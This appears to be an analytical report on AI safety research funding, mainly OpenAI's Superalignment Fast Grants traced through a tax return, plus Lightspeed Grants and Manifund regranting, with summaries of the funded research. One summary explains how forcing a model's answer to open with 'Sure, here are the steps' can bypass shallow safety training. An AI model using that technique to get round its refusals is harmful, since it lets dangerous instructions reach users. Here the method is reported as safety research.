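Charities list their grants to domestic organisations in Schedule I of Form 990 and briefly state the purpose of each. OpenAI's Form 990 for 2024, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, covers the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that governs the company. Of the 22 entries in its Schedule I, 14 have the purpose "Superalignment Research Grant".

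| Recipient | Amount | Researchers tied to the money so far |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 | None |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 | None |
| Stanford University | $524,000 | An author with the initials RS (probable) |
| Harvard University | $518,000 | None |
| Princeton University | $420,000 | Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 | Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose |
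| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | $230,000 | None |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 | Yu Meng |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 | None |
| University of Michigan | $170,000 | None |
| University of Michigan | $102,000 | None |
| Cornell University | $150,000 | None |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 | None |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 | Chien-Ju Ho |
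| **Total** | **$4,927,000** | |

"None" means that no publications have been traced, though some may exist. Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Cornell, Pennsylvania and Texas, which together received $3.17 million (64 per cent of the total), still need a search by name. It would be premature to judge the programme's output before those searches are done.

All the money except EleutherAI's $250,000 went to universities and the Toyota institute, a graduate school. None of the 14 entries is for an independent researcher, although OpenAI had invited individuals to apply.

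The return's 22 entries add up to $7,610,333, the same total that OpenAI reported for all the nonprofit's grants that year, so the total includes no unlisted grants. The nonprofit also answered "No" when asked whether it had made grants above $5,000 to individuals or to anyone abroad. If OpenAI paid fellowships directly to students, or funded researchers in other countries, it did so by another route, which the return doesn't identify.

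The count excludes two seemingly related grants because nothing links either to the Fast Grants programme. They are $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety for "Research to ensure AI Safety" and $1 million to Meridian Prime for an "AI Safety Fund". Including them would raise the total to $6.26 million.

Cornell and Pennsylvania each received $150,000, the same amount as a fellowship. These may be fellowships that went through the universities, or ordinary grants near the bottom of the permitted range.

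It is also unclear how much Eric Schmidt, OpenAI's partner in the programme, contributed. The nonprofit received $5,023,159 in contributions in 2023, but its tax return doesn't list the donors. In 2024 it received only $4,433.

Sam Altman signed the return on 17 November 2025, 21 months after applications closed. By then a one-year grant made in spring 2024 would have ended. Anyone following the grants while the work was under way had to rely on the recipients' announcements.

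### Matching people to amounts

University announcements can link a researcher to an entry in the return. The University of Virginia's *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems* (2024) describes a $200,000 Superalignment Fast Grant to Yu Meng, an assistant professor of computer science. The return lists the same amount for the university. UVA Engineering named the programme again when Meng appeared on a Forbes list in 2025.

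The match for Washington University in St. Louis is nearly as good. According to the university's announcement, *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models*, Chien-Ju Ho received $133,000 from OpenAI. The announcement doesn't mention the programme, but it appears in the return beside the same amount, so both documents are needed to identify the grant.

Both announcements describe plans, so they show what OpenAI funded but not what the work produced. Meng wanted to improve training on data that is incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistently labelled, and to compare human-generated with AI-generated training data. He also planned to study how training should change as human knowledge grows. Ho wanted to find out when weak human supervision can improve a stronger model. The university compared this to chess, where a modest player may learn more from someone slightly better than from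 a world-class player, whose games contain positions the modest player will rarely face.

The only link found so far between Stanford's $524,000 grant and a publication is an acknowledgement in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), where an author identified as RS thanks Stanford Data Science and "an OpenAI Superalignment grant". This is weak evidence of what the grant funded. The paper has many authors with many funders, and it surveys problems in AI governance, whereas OpenAI had offered the money for technical work on controlling superhuman systems. RS may have joined the project while the grant was paying for other research.

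### Awards that the return doesn't show

The University of Virginia's announcement also gives the only known count of winners. OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, just under 2 per cent, whereas Lightspeed Grants recommended funding roughly 16 per cent of its applications.

There were 50 awards but only 14 entries. Some entries may combine several awards to one university, although Michigan has two separate entries. If each entry was a single award and OpenAI paid out the full $10 million, the other 36 awards totalled $5.07 million, or about $141,000 each. That average would fit if most of the remaining winners were students on $150,000 fellowships, but both assumptions are unproven.

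There is direct evidence that the return omits at least one award. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) credits a Superalignment Fast Grant. Lang and Sontag were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Vijayaraghavan was at Northwestern University, but neither university is in the return. Manifund also lists the Fast Grants among the later funders of Neuronpedia, the interpretability site described above, and no entry is clearly for Neuronpedia. So the gap isn't limited to students and researchers abroad, and a person's or project's absence from the return is poor evidence that OpenAI didn't fund them.

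### Safety training and the first few tokens

Safety training teaches a chat model to refuse dangerous requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues argued that this training often takes a shortcut, changing mainly the first few tokens of the model's answer.

Qi and colleagues connected several known failures of safety training to a shortcut in which the training does little more than make a model likely to open with stock refusal words, such as "I can't help with that". A model trained this way may still continue a harmful answer once one has begun. An attacker who wants instructions for making a poison, for instance, could try to get them by forcing the answer to start with "Sure, here are the steps". They also proposed early methods for making safety training affect more of the answer than its opening words.

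The work appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. Researchers still cite it, including in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), a paper on whether a model's written reasoning makes it safer. Citations are evidence of influence, but they don't show that the findings hold for newer models, which often reason at length before they answer.

OpenAI can claim only part of the credit for the paper. The Fast Grant supported Qi and Panda, two of the eight authors, and Qi also had a Princeton fellowship. The team used computing clusters at Princeton and at the Center for AI Safety, which Jaan Tallinn had helped to fund. The paper was public by June 2024, less than four months after grant applications closed, so the team had probably begun the project before receiving the money. The grant may have paid for later experiments and revisions.

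### Weak teachers and strong students

Two of the four papers that credit the programme concern weak-to-strong generalization, which OpenAI had introduced on the day the grants opened. Like debate, it is meant for supervising models more knowledgeable than people. To imitate that gap, OpenAI's researchers replaced the human supervisor with a small model. According to OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a model at about GPT-2's level could draw out most of GPT-4's abilities, with results close to GPT-3.5's.

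The method, from a paper of the same name by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), uses three models:

1. Researchers train a small model on correct answers to a task. This "weak supervisor" then labels new examples and makes some mistakes.
2. They train a larger model, the "strong student", on those imperfect labels.
3. They train another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its score, the "strong ceiling", is what the larger model can do with good supervision.

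The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the supervisor scores 70, the student scores 85 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 missing points, and the PGR is 0.75. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would score 0, so a student must avoid some of its supervisor's mistakes to score higher. Burns and colleagues found that students sometimes got worse late in training as they learned to reproduce their supervisors' errors.

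EleutherAI, a nonprofit that studies open language models, repeated the experiment in 2024 with models anyone can download. The supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B and the student was Llama 3 8B, which has about sixteen times as many parameters. On four of 25 sets of language tasks, all the models were almost perfect, so there was no gap to recover. On the other 21, the student always beat its supervisor.

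The team then tried to improve on the basic method, mostly without success. They had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the result, but two rounds of this brought no consistent gain. They also used a simple statistical model to read answers from the student's internal activity, then replaced or discarded doubtful labels based on those answers. This usually did worse than ordinary training.

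The most promising change came from Burns and colleagues. It rewards the student for being confident in its own answers even where the supervisor disagrees. The change helped on 16 of the 21 sets of tasks, but two statistical tests of the overall effect gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the improvement could easily be chance. Burns and colleagues had found the change much more effective on larger models, and EleutherAI warned that its negative results might not apply to those models.

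Negative results like these save others from repeating the work. EleutherAI suggested that the basic method might already draw out nearly everything the student knew about these tasks. It also pointed out a limit of the whole approach. Even if a superhuman model generalises well from poor supervision, checking that it did requires answers more reliable than that supervision.

EleutherAI's post has no funding credit. Its subject and year match the $250,000 grant, but that isn't enough to show that the grant funded it.

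### A few good labels or many poor ones

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) objected that supervisors rarely have only poor labels. Supervisors usually have a budget, which they can spend on a few careful judgements or many cheap ones. Burns and colleagues hadn't tested buying fewer, better labels.

Mallen and Belrose give the example of a model that writes complex software. The model may know whether its code contains a security hole, but training it to report this takes examples that experts have checked, and each check is expensive. A developer would want to know how many expert checks are necessary and whether cheap, unreliable checks could replace some of them.

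They tested this on yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks. A correct label cost $1 and a cheap label $0.10, in an invented currency, since real expert judgements could cost far more. The cheap labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which they had first trained on 8,000 correct examples of the task. They trained Llama-3 8B on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones. For each budget, they looked for the mix of cheap and correct labels that gave the highest accuracy on new questions, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

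| Budget | Accuracy from training alone | Accuracy with two solved examples in every prompt | Cheap labels as a share of all labels in the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

With very little money, it was best to buy only cheap labels, because the model learned almost nothing from a handful of correct ones. With plenty of money, it was best to buy only correct labels, and in between, a mixture worked best. The model learned roughly what the task was from the cheap labels, and once it had little more to learn from them, it gained more from each dollar spent on correct labels.

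The last column is based on the number of labels, not the money spent on them. With a budget of $257, nine in ten labels were cheap, but they took only about half of the money because each cost a tenth of the price of the others. With a budget of $1,025, 30 per cent of the labels were cheap and took about 4 per cent of the money, so a buyer with that budget could almost ignore them.

Putting two solved examples in every prompt raised accuracy by up to five percentage points at no extra cost, probably because the examples showed which of the model's abilities the task needed. Accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the training labels, but hardly at all on whether the examples in the prompt were labelled correctly. A model given a few solved examples and no training reached 58 per cent accuracy at every budget, which made it the best option only when the budget was about $5.

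Mallen and Belrose also tried buying correct labels only for the examples where the model was least sure. At $257 this gave 79 per cent instead of 77, a difference close to the variation between repeated runs. This method also means the experts can't begin until the first stage of training has finished.

The results varied with model size. On a broad test of knowledge, even 1,024 correct examples didn't reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, while 256 brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reached 92 per cent with ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's training service accepts, so a mixture had no chance to help. Mallen and Belrose thought the middle range, where a mixture is best, probably exists for larger models too, but at smaller budgets. They called this weak evidence, partly because OpenAI's service differed from their set-up in several ways.

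If larger models do need fewer correct examples, supervision would be easier, since developers could afford to have experts check a few dozen cases very carefully. But all the tasks had known answers and were similar to material in the models' training data. When no person can reliably judge an answer, correct labels may be unavailable at any price. Mallen and Belrose acknowledged that they didn't know how well their tasks represented problems that challenge human experts. They also didn't test whether any method is right more than 99 per cent of the time, as a safety check might need to be.

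The paper acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy, Superalignment Fast Grants and the computing company CoreWeave. It appeared in October 2024, about eight months after applications closed, so the grant could have paid for much of the work. Of the four papers that credit the programme, this one has the clearest connection to it, because a recipient named in the tax return published research on one of the directions OpenAI had requested and acknowledged the grant.

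### Why a student can beat its teacher

Experiments show that a student often improves on its teacher, but they don't explain why. Lang and colleagues set out to prove when this should happen, and separated two effects. In "pseudolabel correction", the student is right on examples that the teacher labelled wrongly. In "coverage expansion", it does well on examples that the teacher didn't label.

Their running example is a crude teacher for film or product reviews. It labels reviews containing "incredible" as positive and those containing "horrible" as negative, and leaves the rest unlabelled. A student that only counts words could learn the same two rules, matching the teacher perfectly but being useless on every other review. A student that starts from a language model's representation of the text's meaning does better than the teacher on the labelled reviews and reasonably well on the rest.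 A theory that ignores the student's existing knowledge therefore can't explain the effect.

An earlier theoretical bound has this weakness. If the teacher labels a share P(S) of the examples, leaves a share P(T) without labels and is wrong on a fraction α of those it labels, the bound in this example is

$$\text{student's error} \le P(S)\cdot 4\alpha(1-\alpha) + P(T)$$

Suppose the teacher labels half of the reviews and is wrong on 20 per cent of those. The bound then guarantees only that the student is wrong on at most 82 per cent of all reviews, whereas a coin toss would be wrong on 50 per cent. The bound is valid, but it can't explain why students do well.

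Lang and colleagues' explanation depends on neighbours, which are examples with similar meanings, such as paraphrases. "An incredible waste of time" and "a horrible waste of time" are neighbours and both are negative, but the teacher labels the first as positive.

Suppose the teacher labels 80 of 100 negative reviews correctly and 20 wrongly. The 20 have 40 neighbours among the 80, and the student gives neighbours the same answer. If the student copies the teacher's mistake on the 20, it must also call the 40 neighbours positive, so it disagrees with the teacher 40 times. If it calls all 100 negative, it disagrees only 20 times. Training rewards agreement with the teacher, so here it pushes the student towards the correct labels. If the 20 had only 10 such neighbours, copying the mistake would cause only 10 disagreements, and training would push the student towards the mistake.

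The formal condition is called expansion. Let B be the wrongly labelled examples, A the correctly labelled ones, and N(U) all the neighbours of a group U. The condition holds if, for every group U that makes up more than a share q of B,

$$P(N(U)\mid A) > c\,P(U\mid B)$$

In the example, the 20 wrongly labelled reviews together have half of the correctly labelled reviews as neighbours, so the condition holds for that group for any c below 0.5. With a higher c, mistakes have more correctly labelled neighbours and are harder to copy.

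Real models sometimes give different answers to paraphrases of the same text. Most earlier proofs of this kind assumed a student that never or almost never does this, but Lang and colleagues assumed only that the student is consistent on average. If a student's answers differ between a text and a random neighbour 1 per cent of the time overall, then for at least 90 per cent of texts they differ no more than 10 per cent of the time. The proof still holds if the student is erratic on the few remaining texts. Lang and colleagues also proved that researchers can test for expansion with a limited sample of data, and found evidence for it in experiments they described as limited in scope.

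The theory also suggests that weak supervision would fail if people misjudged a whole class of questions in the same way, for example by always accepting a certain kind of false argument. The wrongly labelled examples would then have few correctly labelled neighbours, and the student would learn the mistake. People worry that this will happen when they supervise superhuman models. Success in an experiment with scattered mistakes is therefore little evidence that weak supervision would work in that case.

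Lang and colleagues' paper was public in May 2024, about three months after applications closed, so they must have done much of the work before any grant money arrived. It appeared at the NeurIPS conference later that year, and there is now a sizeable body of theory on weak-to-strong generalization. Others have since proved versions of the effect for simple networks, and *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) extends this work to how errors fall as data or models grow. OpenAI's December 2023 paper probably did more to start this research than any single grant.

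### After OpenAI dissolved the team

OpenAI formed the superalignment team in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024, as the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Both had worked on the launch of the Fast Grants. Applications for the grants closed only three months before OpenAI dissolved the team, so anyone with a one-year grant did most of the work afterward.

The dissolution doesn't seem to have stopped the grant payments. The University of Virginia announced Meng's grant four months later, in September 2024, and said the project would begin soon. The tax return gives no payment dates, but it records the full $200,000 for the university. Mallen and Belrose thanked the programme in October.

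The promised contact with OpenAI's researchers was more vulnerable, because the Slack workspace and office hours depended on staff having time for outside projects, and the quarterly emails were useful only if someone at OpenAI wanted to read them. At least some contact took place. Mallen and Belrose thanked Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who co-wrote OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper, for feedback on early stages and drafts of their work, but they didn't mention whether the feedback came through the programme or an existing acquaintance.

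The fellowships were most at risk, because OpenAI had said only that it hoped to continue them, and the people who had expressed that hope were leaving. Among the grantees, students who had planned a second year around that possibility would have the accounts most worth collecting.

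## Whether the money, the speed and the delegated choice made a difference

All three programmes paid for work that people still use or cite, but some of it would have appeared without them. The evidence on how much of it would have is indirect and comes from what other funders paid the same recipient, who paid first, and what the recipients say. This evidence can mislead, often by making the funder's contribution look larger than it was.

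### What other funders would have paid

Apollo Research, FAR AI and Palisade Research each got recommendations from both Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own round in the second half of 2023.

| Recipient | Lightspeed Grants | The fund and Survival and Flourishing .Com | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | $277,169 | $605,331 | $882,500 |
| FAR AI | $472,577 | $404,000 | $876,577 |
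| Palisade Research | $401,627 | $164,000 | $565,627 |

The two programmes used different evaluators, so the table shows two separate endorsements, but the amounts are linked. The Survival and Flourishing Fund allowed for Lightspeed's amounts by aiming at a total for each recipient, and it seems to have subtracted them from that total. Apollo's amounts are not round numbers, but they add up to exactly $882,500. The two recommendations for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $22,125 and $397,875, add up to exactly $420,000.

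The fund still recommended more money for all three organisations, so its target for each must have been higher than Lightspeed's amount. If Lightspeed had recommended nothing, the fund would presumably have recommended the full total itself. Lightspeed's $1.15 million therefore probably made very little difference to how much these three organisations received. The same reasoning applies to eleven recipients in the table, which account for about $2.2 million, or 23 per cent, of Lightspeed's money.

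That money may still have done good elsewhere, because the fund could spend what it saved on applicants it would otherwise have turned down. But Tallinn was the largest donor to both rounds and may have planned a single budget for them. The fund's own round came to $9.16 million, near the bottom of its forecast of $9 million to $21 million, which is consistent with a single budget but doesn't prove there was one.

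The 68 Lightspeed rows without a named charity, which include nearly all the individuals, list no money from the fund's own round. That round went almost entirely to organisations and to projects with a charity behind them, so the zeros aren't evidence that these people had no other source of money. Their main alternative was the Long-Term Future Fund. Bergal reported that it accepted 37.4 per cent of applications between January 2022 and April 2023. By July 2023 it had put on hold about 40 per cent of the grants that met its standard for funding, so an average applicant that month had roughly a 22 per cent chance (0.374 × 0.6) of getting money without a long wait.

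This estimate is crude. The fund had raised its bar at the end of 2022, and 28 per cent of its earlier grants that year would have failed the new one, so the figure for an average applicant was probably a little lower. People who won a Lightspeed grant were presumably better than average, so their chances were higher. A chance of roughly 30 to 50 per cent seems reasonable for an individual in July 2023, and rather more by the autumn, when the fund had raised new money. The chance was much higher for an established organisation with several funders.

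Lists of other funders' payments are also incomplete. The Lightspeed table has a $20,000 row for "Khan AI Debate Oversight". This is probably the Khan who led the debate study that Perez supervised, so Lightspeed may deserve a little of the credit for a paper that otherwise seems attributable to Manifund. Checking only one funder's records would miss overlaps like this.

### Who paid first, and what recipients say

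Joel Becker, who had one of Manifund's small budgets, later wrote that he was the first donor to nearly all of the projects he funded and that most of them went on to get significant money from others. This is good evidence that he moved early, but much weaker evidence that he caused the later funding, because a project that several funders like could have found money without him.

Becker gave $2,500 to Holly Elmore's campaign for a moratorium on frontier AI, and Lightspeed recommended $88,900 for what is clearly the same campaign. Applications to Lightspeed closed on 6 July, and Manifund announced its programme only at about that time. Elmore therefore very probably applied to Lightspeed before Becker had any money to give, so his gift can hardly have prompted her application, though it may have encouraged Lightspeed's evaluators.

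Becker's account also contains better evidence. Robert Long, Zhonghao He and Alexa Pan asked for money only because of him, he wrote, so no other funder had an application from them to accept. They received $10,450 of the $51,000 he awarded. He also held back from some projects that excited him because he expected better-informed funders to pay for them, and those funders did. He seems to have been fairly good at telling which projects needed his money.

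An early grant can help someone win later funding whatever the quality of the project. Thijs Bol of the University of Amsterdam and his colleagues compared early-career applicants to a Dutch research funder, including those rated just above the cut-off. Winning the first grant helped people win later ones, according to The Scientist's *Study*, partly because those who missed out were less likely to apply again. Follow-on funding is therefore a poor measure of how well a regrantor chose. The grant can still cause it, since a stipend may keep someone applying who would otherwise have given up.

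Only recipients know what they would have done without a grant, but they have reasons to overstate how much it helped. Hoogland told Richardson that Manifund's grant let the Timaeus team start months earlier and helped it win later funding. He was speaking to a past funder that might fund him again. Richardson thought the later funding would probably have come anyway.

### What a four-month head start is worth

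Suppose a grant pays for a $100,000 project, and there was an 80 per cent chance that another funder would have paid for it four months later. There is then an 80 per cent chance that the grant only made the project happen four months sooner, and a 20 per cent chance that the project would not have happened without it. The grant deserves some credit even though another funder would probably have paid, but not credit for the full $100,000 of research.

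To put a number on this, let $p$ be the chance of later funding and $d$ the share of the project's value that a four-month delay would destroy. The share of the project's value that the grant bought is

$$(1-p) + p\,d$$

If the delay would reduce the project's value by a fifth, the grant added 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 of that value, or $36,000.

| Chance of later funding | Delay destroys 5% of the value | Delay destroys 20% | Delay destroys 50% |
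|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $24,000 | $36,000 | $60,000 |
| 30% | $71,500 | $76,000 | $85,000 |

When later funding is unlikely, most of the grant's value comes from the project happening at all, so the loss from delay hardly matters. If the project would probably be funded later anyway, the grant's value depends almost entirely on how much would be lost by waiting four months. That loss may be close to zero for a theory paper that nobody is waiting for, but it could be most of the value of a test that a developer would use before releasing a model in the spring.

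The table leaves out the value of what the other funder does with the money it saves. At an 80 per cent chance of later funding, that funder saves an average of $80,000 of the $100,000 it might have spent. If its next-best project is half as good per dollar, this adds $40,000 of value and raises the grant's total from $36,000 to $76,000. At a 30 per cent chance, the same adjustment raises the total from $76,000 to $91,000. A replaceable grant is therefore less wasteful when other funders have good projects waiting, as the Long-Term Future Fund did in July 2023. The adjustment would be much smaller if the other funder had spare money and no good use for it.

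### Promised and actual reply times

| Funder | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed Grants, early grants | Reply within 14 days | Everyone got a reply within two weeks, according to Habryka |
| Lightspeed Grants, full round | Reply around the start of August | Most rejections arrived about on time; acceptances came later |
| Manifund regranting | Usually under two weeks after a first conversation | Days in at least one case; no overall figure |
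| Superalignment Fast Grants | Reply within four weeks of the deadline, so by 17 March 2024 | Not known |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Eight weeks, on its website | Median of 29 days, but some people waited for months |

Lightspeed Grants' ordinary route was no faster than the typical reply from the Long-Term Future Fund, whose slowness had helped inspire Lightspeed. Applicants rejected by Lightspeed on 8 August had waited 33 days if they applied on the last day, and about two months if they applied in early June. The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time was 29 days over the sixteen months to April 2023, during which it paid out 327 grants.

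However, a median doesn't show the long waits, which had done the most damage to the fund's reputation. It also mixes rejections, which can be quick, with acceptances, which usually take longer. Lightspeed's advantage was that it gave a date and nearly met it, at least for rejections. There were exceptions, including one applicant who heard nothing for several months because the rejection email had bounced.

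The process was less orderly for successful applicants. In late July, Lightspeed told people to expect decisions around 14 August and money by the end of the month. Habryka later explained that he had allowed about a week for donors to decide how much to give and through which evaluators, and that three weeks would have been more realistic. He had also made administrative mistakes because of the number of applications, so the evaluators had to redo some of their figures. Part of the problem is that the S-Process software can't settle anyone's allocation until it has the evaluators' valuations and the donors' budgets, so one busy donor can delay everyone.

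A quick decision didn't always bring quick payment. One early-grant applicant got an answer within a week but still hadn't been paid two months later. Habryka offered advances to such applicants and told some in the full round that their chances were above 95 per cent, though an estimate like that would not have helped anyone pay rent.

Missing a promised decision date may do more harm than taking a long time to decide. *Uncommon career advice* advises funders to "Prioritise reducing late-time over reducing total decision time" and to run fixed rounds with a due date that is easy to meet. An applicant who knows the answer will come on day 90 can take short-term work until then, whereas someone expecting an answer any day can't commit to anything. One grantmaker objected that some of the most valuable grants need a very quick answer, and that assessment times vary so much that a single date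 delays the easy applications and excludes the hard ones. Lightspeed tried to provide both speed and predictability by offering early grants alongside a fixed round, which seems a sensible design even though the payments were slow.

Manifund reported that its grantees got their money faster than some other funders' grantees, but gave no typical time. Individual cases support the claim. Aschenbrenner approved money for Perez's projects a couple of days after Perez contacted him. Kleinwaks backed a biosecurity team that wanted to submit a proposal to the British government by October, and she could cover the full $41,700 from her own budget. By contrast, Chen once waited about five months for the Survival and Flourishing Fund to decide on an application from Manifund. These are selected examples, though, and a median for all 54 grants would be more informative.

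OpenAI's process was "fast" more in its form and review than in the total wait. OpenAI opened applications two months before the deadline and promised to reply within four weeks after it. Someone who applied on the first day could have waited 94 days for an answer without OpenAI breaking that promise.

Specialist funders can also be quick at the first stage. In its 2025 *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy asked for a 300-word expression of interest and aimed to respond within two weeks. Strong applicants then wrote a full proposal. A short first form saves time for weak applicants and for any kind of funder.

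### What the COVID-19 Fast Grants survey can show

The best-known evidence for fast grantmaking comes from outside AI safety. In April 2020, a small group including the entrepreneur Patrick Collison set up Fast Grants to fund COVID-19 research. Scientists filled in a form designed to take under half an hour. The first recipients heard back within 48 hours, and later rounds took up to two weeks. At least three reviewers read each funded application, but a project could succeed if one or two of them were enthusiastic. The programme raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants from over 6,000 applications.

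The founders then surveyed recipients and published the results in Future (2021). Of those who answered, 64 per cent said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32 per cent said the grant had sped it up by "a few months". The article doesn't give the number of respondents or the response rate. If only the most grateful half of recipients replied, the figure for all recipients could be much lower than 64 per cent.

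The larger problem is that the survey covered only winners, which even a perfect response rate would not fix. They were telling their own funder what they would have done without its money, and people often underestimate how hard they would have looked for funding elsewhere. The founders thought it quite possible that most winners would have found funding eventually. Their best guess was that the programme had brought some quite important work forward by perhaps six months.

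The setting also differed from AI safety in 2023. Fast Grants went to scientists who already ran research programmes and mostly had laboratories. The disease they faced was killing thousands of people a day, so a delay of a few months was plainly harmful. A slow reply may do more harm to an independent researcher, who has no employer to fall back on, but the research is seldom as urgent. The survey makes it believable that fast funding can matter a great deal, but it can't be used to estimate a percentage for Lightspeed or Manifund.

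A better test would include applicants who were not funded. *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020) covered everyone who applied to the Swiss National Science Foundation for project funding between 2005 and 2019. Reviewers had scored each proposal, so the study could compare funded and unfunded researchers whose proposals were of similar quality. Funding led to more publications, and the effect was larger than earlier studies had found.

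Lightspeed Grants could support a similar study. It rejected about 500 applications, and its evaluators recorded numerical valuations of many of them. It later reversed some rejections only because a donor gave more money in August or later. Comparing the recipients of those grants with applicants who narrowly missed out would come closer to measuring the effect of the money than any list of successes. The sample would be small, though, and the study would have to count very different kinds of work.

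### Busy regrantors and idle budgets

Delegation is meant to let people who already know where money would do the most good decide how to spend it. They still need time to make grants, and several of the best-known regrantors had little. Manifund found that the five people with large budgets made fewer grants than the others and discussed them less. It concluded that a $400,000 budget was too small to justify much of their time, although it was eight times a small regrantor's.

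Much of the money in the big budgets was still unspent two weeks before the end of 2023. Hendrycks, Hubinger and Gleave then recommended enough grants to use up the rest. They offered more than Manifund had left, so it had to refuse two grants it would normally have approved, and it apologised to both applicants. Manifund doubted that the best opportunities had all turned up in late December. The regrantors could have either found better projects earlier in the year or funded these ones sooner. In both cases, a programme built for speed was slow to spend its money, partly because the budgets expired at the end of the year and the regrantors had no reason to act before then.

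Hubinger also made nine grants, far more than any of the other four. So someone with a demanding job at a frontier lab could still be a good regrantor, but on this evidence a funder shouldn't expect more than one in five such people to be one.

The small regrantors initiated one grant for every $36,000 in their pool, while the large regrantors initiated one for every $280,000. These figures measure activity, not quality, and a $400,000 grant to one good team may achieve more than forty small ones. Still, finding new projects was part of the argument for regranting, and the regrantors with the smallest budgets found most of them. The anonymous donor, D, was also content with the large regrantors. In September, before the December rush, D judged their grants to be somewhat better than expected.

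Becker's experience raises a doubt about the theory. He had expected his advantage to be an unusually large professional network, but only one of his eight grants came from asking that network for recommendations, and only one, to Robert Long, relied on private knowledge he would have had anyway. He guessed that good leads come from in-person conversations, which he had few of that year, and that a fraction of $50,000 was too little to prompt anyone to suggest founding an organisation. The people he asked also didn't usually look out for new projects.

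Neuronpedia supports the same conclusion. Chen found it through the open call, and he spent half of his budget on projects from that call. Delegation contributed a person willing to take a small risk without asking a committee, rather than a way to find projects.

Regrantors disagreed about how far the model could grow. Becker could think of more than $400,000 of grants he would have liked to make in five months. But he felt that his returns fell sharply after the first $10,000, because after his best idea, donors were betting on his taste rather than his private information. Abramovitch was confident that he could give away more than $500,000 a year, and Chen thought most small regrantors could handle $200,000 to $500,000. The large regrantors' unspent budgets somewhat support Becker's view.

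Unpaid regrantors also make a programme look cheaper than it is. Becker estimated that his grants would have taken him about 59 hours if he had worked efficiently. At the roughly $60 an hour that the Long-Term Future Fund's parent organisation offered its grantmakers, that time would have cost about $3,500, or 7 per cent of the money he gave. Fast Grants, by comparison, kept its overhead below 3 per cent. Assessing small grants is expensive whoever does it, and regranting shifts much of that cost to volunteers.

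### Manifund's later test for a good regrant

By 2025, Manifund had a clearer idea of what regranting was for. Richardson looked for early-stage projects that needed money quickly, that Open Philanthropy might miss, and that drew on a regrantor's particular expertise. The aim was to fund projects that would not otherwise have had the money. Chen compared a good regrant to an angel investment in an undervalued founder, and a poor one to giving more money to a company that had already raised plenty.

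Richardson gave three examples of poor fits. Aschenbrenner granted Epoch AI $200,000 for a new benchmark, with almost no public detail and at the risk of helping developers make AI more capable. Hendrycks granted $250,000 to a publication run by his own organisation. Gleave granted $100,000 to SaferAI, which had other funders and seemed short of management experience as well as money. Hendrycks disputed his inclusion in the list, and Gleave still defended his choice, partly because SaferAI couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money.

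None of these was part of the 2023 programme. The SaferAI grant dates from February 2025, and the publication had launched only two weeks before Richardson wrote. The review gives no date for the Epoch grant, but it must have come from a later budget because Aschenbrenner had spent his whole 2023 allowance on Perez's projects.

Chen saw a pattern in the three cases, in which a single, extremely busy regrantor gave $100,000 or more to an established organisation with plenty of money. All of these warning signs except busyness, which is hard to measure, can be checked in the five largest safety grants of 2023.

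| 2023 grant | $100,000 or more | Recipient already well funded | Only one regrantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects supervised by Perez | Yes | No, short of money for computing | Yes |
| Apollo Research | Yes | Yes, about $2 million from others | No |
| MATS | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pan and Li | Yes | No | Yes |
| Timaeus | Yes | No | No |

Only the Timaeus grant shows neither of the last two signs. The other four came to $1,115,000, more than half of the year's grant money, so by its own later standard Manifund spent much of its money where regranting had no special advantage. The signs are weak evidence of whether the grants were good. Perez's projects show two of the three signs but probably led to one of the most useful papers that Manifund funded. Chen made the same point about his list, adding that it can be right for a regrantor to spend their whole budget on one grant.

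Having several regrantors on a project can also delay its funding. Chen remembered a "game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo, in which everyone agreed that the projects were good but waited for somebody else to spend their budget on them. The S-Process removes the reason to wait by giving refunds, but Manifund's regrantors had no such mechanism, so a project that everyone liked could take longer to get funded than one that only a single regrantor was enthusiastic about.

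### The case for specialists and committees

A well-run committee has several advantages over sixteen regrantors with separate budgets. Its members see hundreds of applications and can compare them, whereas a regrantor mostly sees what friends and the open call bring in. Paid specialists have time to check references, follow up on grants and learn from their mistakes. When one of them has a conflict of interest, a colleague can take over the decision. A committee also needn't be slow, since the Long-Term Future Fund made about twenty grants a month.

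Committees also protect against the most optimistic person in the room. Suppose a project would do harm, and each of sixteen regrantors has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good one. If they judge independently and any of them can fund it, the chance that somebody does is

$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56$$

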